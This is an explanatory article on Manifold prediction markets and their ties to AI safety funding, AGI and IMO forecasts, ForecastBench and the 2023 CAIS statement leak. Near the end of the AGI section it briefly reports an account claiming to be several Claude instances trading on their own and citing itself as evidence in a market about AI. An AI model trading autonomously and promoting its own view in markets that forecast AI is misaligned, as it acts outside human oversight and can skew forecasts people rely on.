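# Manifold Markets' influence on AI safety discussion and forecasting culture

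## What Manifold is and how its prices arise

Manifold, formerly Manifold Markets, is a prediction market website where anyone can post a question about the future and other people bet on the answer with play money. Traders buy shares that pay out if a stated event happens. If a share that would pay 1 unit sells for 0.30, traders collectively treat the event as about 30% likely, so the price serves as a public probability. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded the site in December 2021, and Stephen Grugett is its chief executive. Users have bet on the 2024 US presidential election, the Oscars and whether a particular user would read *War and Peace* within the year. They also bet on AI, including when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, will arrive. People worried about AGI had close ties to Manifold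 from its first months, partly because they funded it.

### Who paid for it

Some of Manifold's earliest money came through Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Grants Results* lists $20,000 for the three founders, who were then running a play-money test version called mantic.markets. Many of the blog's readers are rationalists (an online community interested in reasoning well under uncertainty) or effective altruists (who look for the most effective ways of doing good). Fear of an AI catastrophe was common in both groups long before chatbots made it a mainstream subject. In his note on the grant, however, Alexander was interested in the market's odd design and didn't mention AI.

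The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund that supports a lot of AI safety research, followed in February 2022 with $200,000 to cover the founders' pay for four months. Linchuan Zhang, who assessed the application, explained the decision in the fund's grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Zhang wanted to draw three strong engineers into effective altruist work and keep a fast software team together, and wrote that the grant was at the time "not an investment into the prediction market itself". By June 2023 Zhang was less sure what the money had bought, but still valued Manifold for "training epistemics", which roughly means giving people practice at forming and testing beliefs.

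Zhang also had authority to direct money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and led its investment in Manifold. The Future Fund's $1.5 million came in three parts: $250,000 outright, $750,000 on condition that Manifold raise the same amount from others, and a $500,000 grant that let users turn their play-money winnings into donations to charity. *Future Fund*, an archive page of old Astral Codex Ten passages, preserves the list of causes that the fund announced at its launch, which included both prediction markets and AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend).

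The largest sum came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn makes grants. In its first round of 2022, the fund recommended $343,000 for Manifold and $1,274,000 for the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,241,000 for Manifold and $3,247,000 for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Three of the six people who advised on that round agreed to be named: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo. All three have written about the dangers of advanced AI.

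The funding totals about $3.3 million, nearly all of it from funders who counted AI risk among their main concerns. None of them said they were funding Manifold because it would forecast AI well. The money explains why the site and the AI safety world shared donors, assessors and early users, but it isn't evidence that Manifold's prices changed anyone's mind.

### Anyone can ask, and the asker decides

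James Grugett, introducing Manifold on the Effective Altruism Forum, said it aimed to be "Twitter for prediction markets", where users post questions as freely as they post opinions. On older forecasting sites, a core team chose the questions. The person who writes a Manifold question usually also decides its outcome, which traders call the resolution. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, written in 2022, lists four options: YES, NO, N/A and a percentage. N/A cancels the market and reverses every trade. If the writer resolves at 30%, a holder of 100 YES shares gets 30 units and a holder of 100 NO shares gets 70.

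Alexander immediately saw the problem with this. Questions could be "arbitrarily subjective", traders had no appeal, and someone could rule fairly for months to build a reputation and then cheat on a big market. But the same freedom lets people ask questions that no committee would have approved, such as whether a political programme will succeed in the opinion of a named blogger. Strictly speaking, a Manifold price is the probability that a particular person will rule YES under a particular wording. The difference between that and the probability of the event itself hardly matters for a football result, but it matters a good deal for AGI because every question writer defines AGI in their own way.

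Manifold's play money is called mana. Users cannot turn it into cash, and Manifold tells newcomers that traders are competing for "social prestige" and a sense of progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* calls this "a reputation system in disguise", since a growing mana balance shows that its owner forecasts well. Users could also buy mana with dollars, which might have made balances a less reliable sign of skill, but Alexander answered that the site bases reputation on trading profits, which exclude purchased mana.

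From September 2024 to March 2025, Manifold users could also trade on selected questions in "sweepcash", a currency worth about a dollar a unit. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) had reported that Manifold, whose growth and revenue were unimpressive, would use a loophole in US gambling law for sweepstakes. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the cash and mana markets on a question shared a page and a comment thread, but only residents of eligible US states who had verified their identity could trade in the cash one. Stephen Grugett announced the end of sweepcash trading in a March 2025 letter to Manifold's investors, and the last cash markets closed on 28 March. Fewer people had used them than the company hoped, and the second currency made the site confusing. Federal rules had also changed so that regulators no longer blocked election and sports betting, which favoured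 licensed rivals such as Kalshi. Manifold went back to using only mana, with a staff of three.

Manifold's prices come from a fairly small group of users. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, put the number of active users at around 10,000 when they ran an experiment on the site. That was before sweepcash, so the figure is more than two years old. They note that Manifold is nonetheless the largest prediction market site in the world by number of markets. Grugett wrote in his letter that a "significant fraction" of active users work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and financial firms such as Jane Street. He gave no percentage, and he had a reason to exaggerate because he was proposing to earn money by helping such companies recruit. He also wrote that Manifold meant to become the leading platform for AI forecasting and discussion.

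### From a bet to a probability

On Manifold, a program called an automated market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares and trades with anyone, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet. The program can always make more shares because one YES share and one NO share together are worth exactly 1 mana, however the question resolves.

In the simplest form of the rule, the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, and the program keeps the product *y* × *n* constant. The probability it displays is *n* / (*y* + *n*). YES shares become dearer as they become scarcer in the pool. Suppose the pool starts with 100 of each, so that the price is 50%, and someone bets 50 mana on YES (leaving fees aside):

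1. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 150 of each.
2. It hands over enough YES shares to bring the product back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, 66.7 YES shares must stay behind, so the trader gets 83.3.
3. The new probability is 150 / (66.7 + 150), or about 69%.

The trader has paid 0.60 mana a share on average, more than the opening price of 0.50, because the price rose during the purchase. If the answer is YES, the shares pay 83.3 mana, a profit of 33.3. That profit comes out of the pool, which started with 100 mana and ends with 66.7. The question's writer normally supplied those 100 mana as the fee for opening the market, in effect paying other people for information. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* says that the fee goes into this pool and not to the company, and that the writer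 gets less of it back the closer the final price was to the truth.

The same bet does far less in a deeper pool.

| YES and NO shares at the start | Mana bet on YES | Shares received | Price after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 50 | 83.3 | 69.2% |
| 1,000 of each | 50 | 97.6 | 52.4% |
| 1,000 of each | 500 | 833.3 | 69.2% |

How far a bet moves the price depends on its size relative to the pool. Pushing the price from 50% to 90% takes 200 mana in the small pool and 2,000 in the large one. Traders call this depth liquidity, and they call a market with little of it thin.

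Manifold's actual rule for yes-or-no questions is slightly more general. Manifold's documentation for programmers gives it as *y*ᵖ × *n*¹⁻ᵖ = *k*, where *k* stays constant as people trade and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that initially depends on the opening probability the question's writer chose. The displayed probability is *pn* / (*pn* + (1 − *p*)*y*). When *p* is one half, both formulas reduce to the simple ones above.

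The extra parameter saves mana. Under the simple rule, a question writer with 100 mana who wants to open at 33% can put in 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares, and the other 50 NO shares go unused. Adjusting *p* lets the market use all of them. A user called Eliza explained in a post on the site, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), that multiple-choice markets never got this improvement and their *p* stays at one half.

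This process yields a sensible forecast only if traders bet on what they believe. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader who thinks the event is likelier than the price implies buys YES, and one who thinks it is less likely buys NO. The price settles at a compromise that gives more weight to traders who have more mana and are more willing to stake it. On Manifold, those are mostly longtime users. Bayesian Investor points out in *Manifold Markets* (2024) that competent traders who have been active for years accumulate enough mana to outweigh newcomers.

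### What a thin price is worth

A quoted price therefore means little unless the reader also knows the market's liquidity. In December 2025, a Manifold market on whether the site itself would become hugely popular by the end of 2026 stood at 14%. The criteria included reaching 10,000 daily or 100,000 monthly users. That price came from about four traders and 151 mana, and a fifth trader with a firm opinion might well have moved it. A screenshot of the price alone would not show how few people had traded.

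The amount of mana in a market can mislead too. According to Eliza's post, mana has inflated, and 100 mana in 2023 was worth about as much as 1,000 in 2025, so pools from different years are not directly comparable. In multiple-choice markets, the stated total can also overstate the value of added liquidity. In Eliza's example, three answers stand at 80%, 10% and 10%, and someone adds 1,000 mana of liquidity. The stated total rises from 1,000 to 2,000, but the pool's value rises by only 377, because the program discards shares that its fixed *p* cannot use.

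Manifold argues on its *Calibration* page that when a price is wrong, traders can profit by moving it back toward the truth. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well this works on 817 Manifold markets. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet, then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the difference between the groups was still visible after 60 days.

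Markets with more traders, more comments or a matching question on another forecasting site were harder to shift. A smaller follow-up in the sweepcash markets had much the same result, so real money did not prevent the effect. The researchers suspect that their nudges lasted because they were small enough to look like someone's honest opinion, and that a very large push would convince fewer people. Bayesian Investor thinks deliberate manipulation is rare on Manifold, which may well be right, but a user with a mistaken hunch can have the same effect.

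### Scoring the forecasts

Judging whether the prices deserve trust requires comparing them with what happened, and three measures are commonly used for this.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 questions stand at 70% and about 70 of them resolve YES, the prices at that level are well calibrated. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, not a single one. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless. If 30% of a set of questions resolve YES, someone who says 30% for every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will resolve YES.

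The Brier score reflects that failing. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Manifold's Calibration page showed an overall score of 0.174 in January 2026, on questions with at least 15 traders. But the score also depends on how hard the questions were, so a site full of near-certainties will get a low score with no particular insight.

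The Brier skill score allows for this by comparing the forecasts with the base rate, the share of comparable questions that resolved YES. It equals 1 minus the forecasts' Brier score divided by the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who does no better than the base rate gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. If the base rate is 30%, always forecasting 30% gives a Brier score of 0.21, so forecasts that score 0.14 on the same questions have a skill score of 1 − 0.14/0.21, or about 0.33.

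## How journalists, AI researchers and policymakers have cited Manifold on AI

In December 2022, when Manifold was a year old, the journalist Walter Frick predicted that reporters, who already quoted prediction markets at election time, would start using them for other stories in 2023. In Nieman Lab's *Journalists wake up to the power of prediction markets*, he reasoned that online crowds were now forecasting almost everything, such as whether Twitter would survive Elon Musk. He wanted reporters to treat the markets' prices as financial journalists treat stock prices, both as news and as one source among several. Frick had a stake in this, since he ran a newsletter that asked its readers for forecasts. He was roughly right about 2023, but the story that brought Manifold to reporters' attention was not about AI.

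### LK-99

In July 2023, scientists in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, meaning it carried electricity without resistance. If true, this would have meant better power lines, batteries and computers. The main market on the claim, Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), eventually drew about 6,600 traders and 55 million mana in trades. Manifold told its investors that LK-99 was its largest growth event so far, with 277,000 unique visitors in 30 days and a peak of 3,500 daily users. The company credited its design, saying that users had posted superconductor questions before the news broke, newcomers could start betting at once with play money, and no regulator had to approve anything. It also noted that changes in the price had themselves become news.

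Vox published an explainer on 7 August that mentioned "wildly varying odds" on the material on prediction markets, without naming a site or giving a number. A week earlier, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, Scott Alexander had passed on a question from a reader meetup about why journalists don't routinely add a forecast to a story like this one. He didn't have a good answer.

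By late August, the LK-99 markets had fallen from the 40s to between 5% and 10%, and Alexander called them "dumb" in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023). The best physicists he knew had been sceptical throughout. On Manifold, the biggest bets on NO came from superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), top-ranked traders and well-known rationalists, while the biggest bettors on YES had no such credentials. He didn't blame play money, because Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, peaked at least as high. He thought media excitement had driven the prices and there were too few skilled traders to correct them. If so, the price partly reflected news coverage and wasn't fully independent evidence for reporters to quote.

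The wording of the questions mattered too. Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools users' stated probabilities without trading, gave a much lower probability than the markets. Alexander thought this was because Metaculus asked whether the *first* attempt to replicate LK-99 would succeed, while the markets asked whether *any* attempt would. Question wording is an even bigger problem in forecasts about AGI.

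### Roose, Newton and the New Yorker

The New York Times podcast Hard Fork discussed Manifold's LK-99 market that summer. Its co-host Kevin Roose later recalled making some snarky comments about gamblers. One of Manifold's founders invited him to Manifest, the company's upcoming forecasting conference in Berkeley, and Roose went. His October 2023 article opened with the price of a market on whether there would be an orgy at the conference, which was 28% when he arrived, 47% on the second day and 100% on the third. He described about 250 tech workers, bloggers, economists and students who believed that betting could correct bad information. The rationalist forum LessWrong carried a long excerpt under the title *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference*.

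Roose also saw insider trading. Manifold had a market on whether the New York Times would write about Manifold in 2023, and a man he was interviewing for the article took out his phone and bet heavily on YES. Manifold's people didn't mind, because they think traders with inside information make prices more accurate.

On the podcast, Roose said he had first seen this kind of betting take off among AI researchers, who liked to bet on the year AGI would arrive or on when an AI-written screenplay would win an Oscar. Roose knew the field, so his account is good evidence that researchers made such bets. But he gave no names or numbers, and he didn't say that a price had changed what any researcher believed or did.

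Roose's co-host, Casey Newton, said play money seemed harmless. But he distrusted the argument that people reason better with something at stake, because cryptocurrency promoters had said the same and he thought the results were poor. Roose mentioned Alexander's idea that the Times could put a small prediction market at the bottom of its articles. Newton expected partisans to flood it, as they had flooded polls on Twitter. Overall, he still found the technology interesting.

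The New Yorker may also have described a Manifold market. In *Among the AI Doomsayers*, Marantz (2024) profiled Katja Grace, lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, and mentioned that she bet on online prediction markets, with questions including "Will AI be a major topic during the 2024 Presidential debates?" and her own dating prospects. Marantz didn't name the site or quote any prices. The site was probably Manifold, since its users can open markets on their private lives and Time magazine had written about its dating markets a month earlier. Marantz used the markets to portray the AI safety scene, not as evidence about AI.

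The clearest press use of a Manifold price on AI came around the end of 2025, in a column by Rocket Drew of The Information, a technology news site. Drew thought the bets might hold clues to what people who follow AI closely expect. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce in the following year that it had developed AGI. Manifold's traders gave about even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036, and Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop it first in two Manifold markets. Drew told readers that Manifold uses play money but did not say, alongside the odds, how its market defined AGI.

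### Prices for AGI, and what they were prices of

In early 2025, a forecasting blogger posted a fuller comparison on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The post gathered all the AGI markets the blogger could find. The table lists its main figures beside later ones.

| When | Site | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Manifold | AI that can do any human intellectual task, before 2026 | 14% |
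| Early 2025 | Manifold | The same, before 2028 | 47% |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus | AI that passes set tests, including robotics | Median of mid-2030 |
| Early 2025 | Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 24% |
| Early 2025 | Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 27% |
| April 2025 | Manifold | AI that can do any human intellectual task, before 2028 | 34% |
| April 2025 | Manifold | The same, before 2036 | 76% |
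| About the end of 2025 | Manifold | AGI before 2036, definition not given | About 50% |
| About the end of 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | 11% to 15% |
| February 2026 or soon after | Manifold | AI that can do any human intellectual task, before 2027 | 3% |

Manifold's traders expected AGI around 2028 and Metaculus's forecasters about two years later, but the two sites defined AGI differently. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and its sister markets for later years required a publicly announced system that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can", including planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Metaculus's question required, among other things, an average of 90% on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), 90% at the first attempt on a programming test called APPS, and skill at robotics. The blogger guessed that robotics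 would come last. An AI that did all of a remote worker's job but couldn't handle physical objects might meet Manifold's definition years before any AI met Metaculus's. The definitions therefore explain some of the gap, though it's impossible to tell how much from the prices. Metaculus's forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their dates running from December 2026 to March 2039.

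On the OpenAI markets, the chance that the company would announce AGI in 2025 was higher than Manifold's 14% chance that anyone would build it. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it. The blogger pointed out that it might do so as a marketing move.

The two Manifold figures for 2036, 76% in April and even odds in Drew's column, may not be comparable. Manifold carries many AGI markets with different definitions, and the even odds may have come from a different one. The gap could also mean that Manifold's users lost a lot of confidence within the year.

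Even a single market's price can move for reasons unrelated to AI. RemNi, the user who wrote the AGI-before-2026 question and related questions, had promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means, but deleted their account in early 2025. The traders then had to work out what would count as AGI. A user called dreev suggested tying the markets to a strict version of the Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell an AI from a human in conversation. Others objected that a good liar could pass such a test without being able to learn, or that AI companies were training their models not to deceive people, so the models might fail for the wrong reason. Some preferred to use a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could be hired for any job done on a computer, as the standard, and one user wanted to cancel all the markets.

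The phrase about learning from experience was especially hard to define. One trader pointed out that it might require a system that constantly retrains itself, or it might include an AI that keeps good notes. dreev disclosed having bet on NO while proposing new criteria, and another user asked for moderators who held no position. During the argument, a single bet of 4,000 mana moved the price from 10% to 5%.

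In November 2025, Manifold's moderators added a rule to the sister market, *Will we get AGI before 2027?* It would resolve NO if a separate market on the year of AGI resolved NO for 2026 and every earlier year. A YES would need closer examination. When someone asked in the comments why the price had dropped, one user answered that excitement over OpenAI's o3 model had faded. Another thought traders had realised that moderators would now make the ruling and would be stricter than RemNi. Readers can't tell from the price alone whether traders had changed their views about AI or about how the market would be resolved.

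The question that stood at 14% in early 2025 had fallen to 1.1% on Manifold later that year. It can't have resolved YES, because AGI before 2026 would also count as AGI before 2027, and traders still had the 2027 question at 3% in February 2026 or soon after. The failure to resolve YES doesn't by itself make 14% a bad forecast. By the time of the 3% estimate, commenters on the market included an account that claimed to be three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trading on their own. It argued that AGI was still a long way off and cited itself as evidence.

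### Manifold questions as research data

AI researchers have also used Manifold questions to measure how well language models forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continually updated test, designed so that no model can have seen the answers in training. At launch, 405 of its 2,060 questions from forecasting sites came from Manifold, compared with 915 from Polymarket and 722 from Metaculus. Another 4,375 questions came from datasets such as economic statistics. Every two weeks the system draws a new set of 1,000 questions, split equally among nine sources, so Manifold's share of each test is larger than its share of the full question bank.

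ForecastBench also uses Manifold's prices to score models. Until a question resolves, it calculates a model's Brier score using the site's price from the previous day in place of the outcome. If that price is 60% and the model answers 70%, the provisional score is 0.01. Once the question resolves, the outcome replaces the price. If a model skips a market question, ForecastBench uses the site's price as the model's answer. A model that is right when the market is wrong will therefore look worse than it is until the question resolves. Karger and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing questions with a lot of trading, which is sensible because a small bet can move the price a long way when there is little trading.

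Danny Halawi, one of the ForecastBench researchers, had already worked with similar data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Halawi and colleagues trained a language model on questions from sites such as Metaculus and Manifold. They used questions that closed after the model's training data ended in mid-2023 and let it search only for news from before that date. They then selected the reasoning that had led to good forecasts and trained the model to produce more of it. The resulting model was almost as accurate as the human crowd.

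ForecastBench has since become a standard reference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, lists it among the three main benchmarks that keep adding new questions, and names Manifold as one of the benchmark's sources. Supplying questions is probably Manifold's most solid contribution to AI research, but it isn't influence over what researchers think about AI risk. The questions can be about anything from elections to wars, and the researchers used Manifold because it had a large supply of them with human forecasts attached.

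### Policymakers

No legislature, government agency or AI safety institute is known to have cited a Manifold price on AI, and Roose, Marantz and Drew didn't mention any such citation when they wrote about these markets. A citation in a think-tank paper or a committee hearing could easily have gone unnoticed, and officials may look at prices that they never cite. But this report has no basis for claiming that Manifold has influenced AI policy.

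Officials have shown interest in prediction markets and, separately, in probabilities of AI catastrophe. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) lists the CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British government analysts among those that have tried small internal markets. According to Marantz, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at a Senate forum in December 2023 asking each person for their "p(doom)", their own probability that AI would wipe out humanity, and no prediction market was involved.

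### The newsroom deals

Frick's prediction has come true, perhaps on a larger scale than he expected, but mostly to the benefit of companies other than Manifold. By early 2026, Kalshi had made deals with CNBC, CNN, Fox News and the Associated Press, and Polymarket with Dow Jones and Substack, according to Nieman Lab's *Prediction markets are breaking the news and becoming their own beat*. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* also uses Polymarket and Kalshi as its main examples when discussing bets on AI.

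Prediction market platforms pay newsrooms, which Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, calls "paid sourcing" in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*. He argues that the platforms are buying legitimacy and new customers. He also worries about how viewers interpret the numbers. A price of 60 cents looks like a 60% poll result on television, but unlike a poll, which tries to represent a population, a price gives more weight to people who bet more, on Manifold as elsewhere.

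Manifold can hardly compete for these deals because it is small and uses only play money again. Its conference, Manifest, still attracts reporters, though they now come to ask about its rivals. One reporter went in June 2026 for *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They’re Not Happy About It* and asked attendees about a new Kalshi advertisement starring Timothée Chalamet, but most of them stared blankly. Forecasters there worried that sports betting could bring down the whole industry.

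The speed that helped Manifold with LK-99 is also less of an advantage now that its rivals list AI questions themselves, but it still has freedom in what to ask. Drew's column used real-money sites for the odds on a company announcement within the next year, which is easy to verify and lets bets pay out soon, and Manifold for the odds on AGI itself, which is a decade out and has no agreed definition.

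## How AI safety writers took up Manifold

The freedom to ask about anything suited AI safety writers, who had been betting on AI in public for years before Manifold existed. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox announced a wager with the economist Robin Hanson on whether the first kind of AGI to dominate would derive from emulations of human brains. Hanson wins if it does. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who fears that AI will soon destroy humanity. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

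Such bets put a disagreement on record, but nobody else could join in and the odds never moved. People who wanted to test their own judgement could use PredictionBook, where they recorded predictions with probabilities and tracked their calibration. In *Track your calibration*, Yudkowsky (2009) expected people to use it mainly because rationalists would challenge each other to put numbers on record. The site had more than 8,374 prediction topics at one point, according to LessWrong. The owner archived the code (TrikeApps, *PredictionBook*) in January 2024. A newer tool, *Fatebook*, has taken its place, and one user preferred it to Manifold because predictions could stay private.

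Scott Alexander described something very like Manifold in 2017 on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He praised Metaculus, then wrote in the comments that he thought a site would really catch on if anyone could post a question and winners took their points from losers, so that a correct but unpopular forecast earned more than an obvious one. PredictionBook let people ask whether their relationships would last the year, but anyone could look like an excellent forecaster there by giving 100% to the sun rising tomorrow. Metaculus had better scoring, but its moderators had to approve each question because most suggestions were too vague. Four years later, Alexander gave a grant to Manifold, which let anyone post questions and used market scoring.

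### The Olympiad bet

In February 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, described his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this contest, the world's best school-age mathematicians get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

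Before anyone had opened a market, Christiano also set out what he would conclude from the result. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome wasn't much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A gold would also raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

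Manifold's Austin Chen then opened a market and announced it in the comments. He also converted Christiano's bits into mana. If both men start with 1,000 mana and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, a gold medal would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of about two to one. Chen suggested that people could compare two commentators' mana balances to decide how seriously to take each of them on AI.

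| When | Price of YES | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | A trader bet heavily on NO |
| July 2024 | 69% | Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard |
| Early 2025 | 85% | OpenAI had released stronger reasoning models |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | Traders were waiting for OpenAI's next model |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% | The 2025 contest was starting |
| 19 July 2025 or soon after | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-level score |

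The early prices were far above both men's estimates, perhaps because so few people had traded. The trader who bet the price down to 40% thought the bet was a good one but complained that the mana would be tied up for years. Manifold considered several remedies, including small interest-free loans, and later offered loans to traders.

Chen had written the question to resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. But Christiano had talked about an AI built before the contest, and Yudkowsky about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. In early 2025, traders argued over whether OpenAI's o3 would count if it solved the 2024 problems well enough for gold. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

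Shortly before that contest, he posted a much longer set of rules on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* (2022). Under these rules, an AI company could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible, but its system had to keep to the human time limits, and the company couldn't run a hundred systems and report the best one. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. By then the market had 2,900 traders, some of whom had thousands of mana at stake and were pressing for an answer. Without the market, the two men might have left these points vague until they had to argue about them. Getting the bet's terms clarified was probably Manifold's most useful contribution here.

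Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The market resolved YES after Christiano confirmed the result. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the result had surprised even many researchers at the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). If so, few traders could have had inside knowledge of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, used the markets to show how surprising the gold-medal result was. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), he wrote that gold had been unlikely according to prediction markets, but he didn't name a site. This was only weakly true on Manifold, since 45% is close to even odds and the same market had been at 82% that spring. A parallel Manifold market with a one-month reporting deadline, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 52% in one copy.

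Polymarket's version, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, relied on two outside prize bodies to say whether an AI had won, and traders eventually bought YES shares at a tenth of a cent. The differences in wording make it hard to say what traders across the markets expected.

People seem to have learned less from the result than Christiano had planned for. Mowshowitz observed that many people already put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%, and that some now gave 40% to dates like 2029. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. A commenter on Christiano's post had lost track of the two men's underlying disagreement.

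### A price with nobody behind it

LessWrong, which hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, creates Manifold markets automatically. Each winter its users review posts from an earlier year and vote on the best, and about fifty enter a permanent collection. Whenever a post reaches 100 karma, the site's measure of upvotes, a program opens a market on whether it will make the top fifty. LessWrong describes the markets as an experiment in giving the review "year-long salience". It had tried forecasting in the review before Manifold existed, when it polled readers in January 2021 on how likely they thought 26 claims from the reviewed posts were. Manifold made it possible to do something similar for hundreds of posts a year with almost no work by the staff.

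Every market opens at 14%. Of the 4,244 posts published in 2024, 364 reached 100 karma, and the list's fifty places amount to about 14% of those. That is a reasonable starting point for an average popular post, but the program also uses it for a fundraising appeal, an April Fools' joke and a notice of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death. One LessWrong user found many such markets with no traders and urged others to take the easy profits. At 14%, a NO share costs 0.86 mana and pays 1 mana if the post misses the list, as an obituary almost certainly will.

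LessWrong's staff welcomed this, because they were in effect paying people to improve the forecasts. But the profits are tiny, perhaps ten cents a post even when users could still convert mana to dollars, and the user mainly wanted practice. Until someone trades, the 14% beside a post is the program's starting estimate and isn't based on anything about that particular post.

People who open markets by hand run into the same problem. In *AI Doom Markets*, Ihor Kendiukhov mentioned having just opened a market on which organisation would be most responsible if AI wiped out humanity, and warned that its probabilities were meaningless because it was still empty. LessWrong's markets carry no such warning, although Manifold shows how many people have traded.

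### The leaked statement

Manifold caused trouble for an AI safety organisation in May 2023. On 20 May, a user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Quinesweeper already knew that one was coming. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

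Traders with no inside knowledge quickly bid the May market down from 50% to 10%. Firstuserhere, a well-known Manifold user who worked on AI, kept buying YES in bets of around 300 mana, then worth about $3. Others kept pushing the price back down. On 23 May, a user called Hyperion saw the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two other users. All three bet heavily on YES.

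CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Quinesweeper sold the YES shares, took the market off Manifold's public lists and asked Manifold whether it could delete a market at an organisation's request. Chen replied that Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. Manifold suggested hiding comments that revealed too much, but correctly warned that this might attract attention.

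The insiders then flooded the comments with jokes, and some users came to believe there was no statement. According to Firstuserhere, a few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying shares cheaply. Jack, the site's top-ranked trader, was 95% sure that someone had inside information, but he thought the release date was uncertain and lost a lot of mana betting against a May release. Katja Grace, an AI Impacts researcher who had signed the statement, heard a rumour about the release time. She stayed up until 2 a.m. refreshing the page, and when the statement appeared she bet the price up from 59% to 92%.

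Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, said the market had created an unnecessary risk. The statement might have leaked before CAIS had a press release ready, which he thought would have "reduced epistemics overall", meaning it would have left the public less well informed. He compared this to rushing out a book before it was ready. Manifold apologised for the stress, but pointed out that CAIS had never contacted it directly and said it would probably keep refusing to delete markets for such reasons. Others objected to the traders' conduct. One critic argued that leaks make people guard information more closely next time, and that the public gains little from hearing of a statement a few days early.

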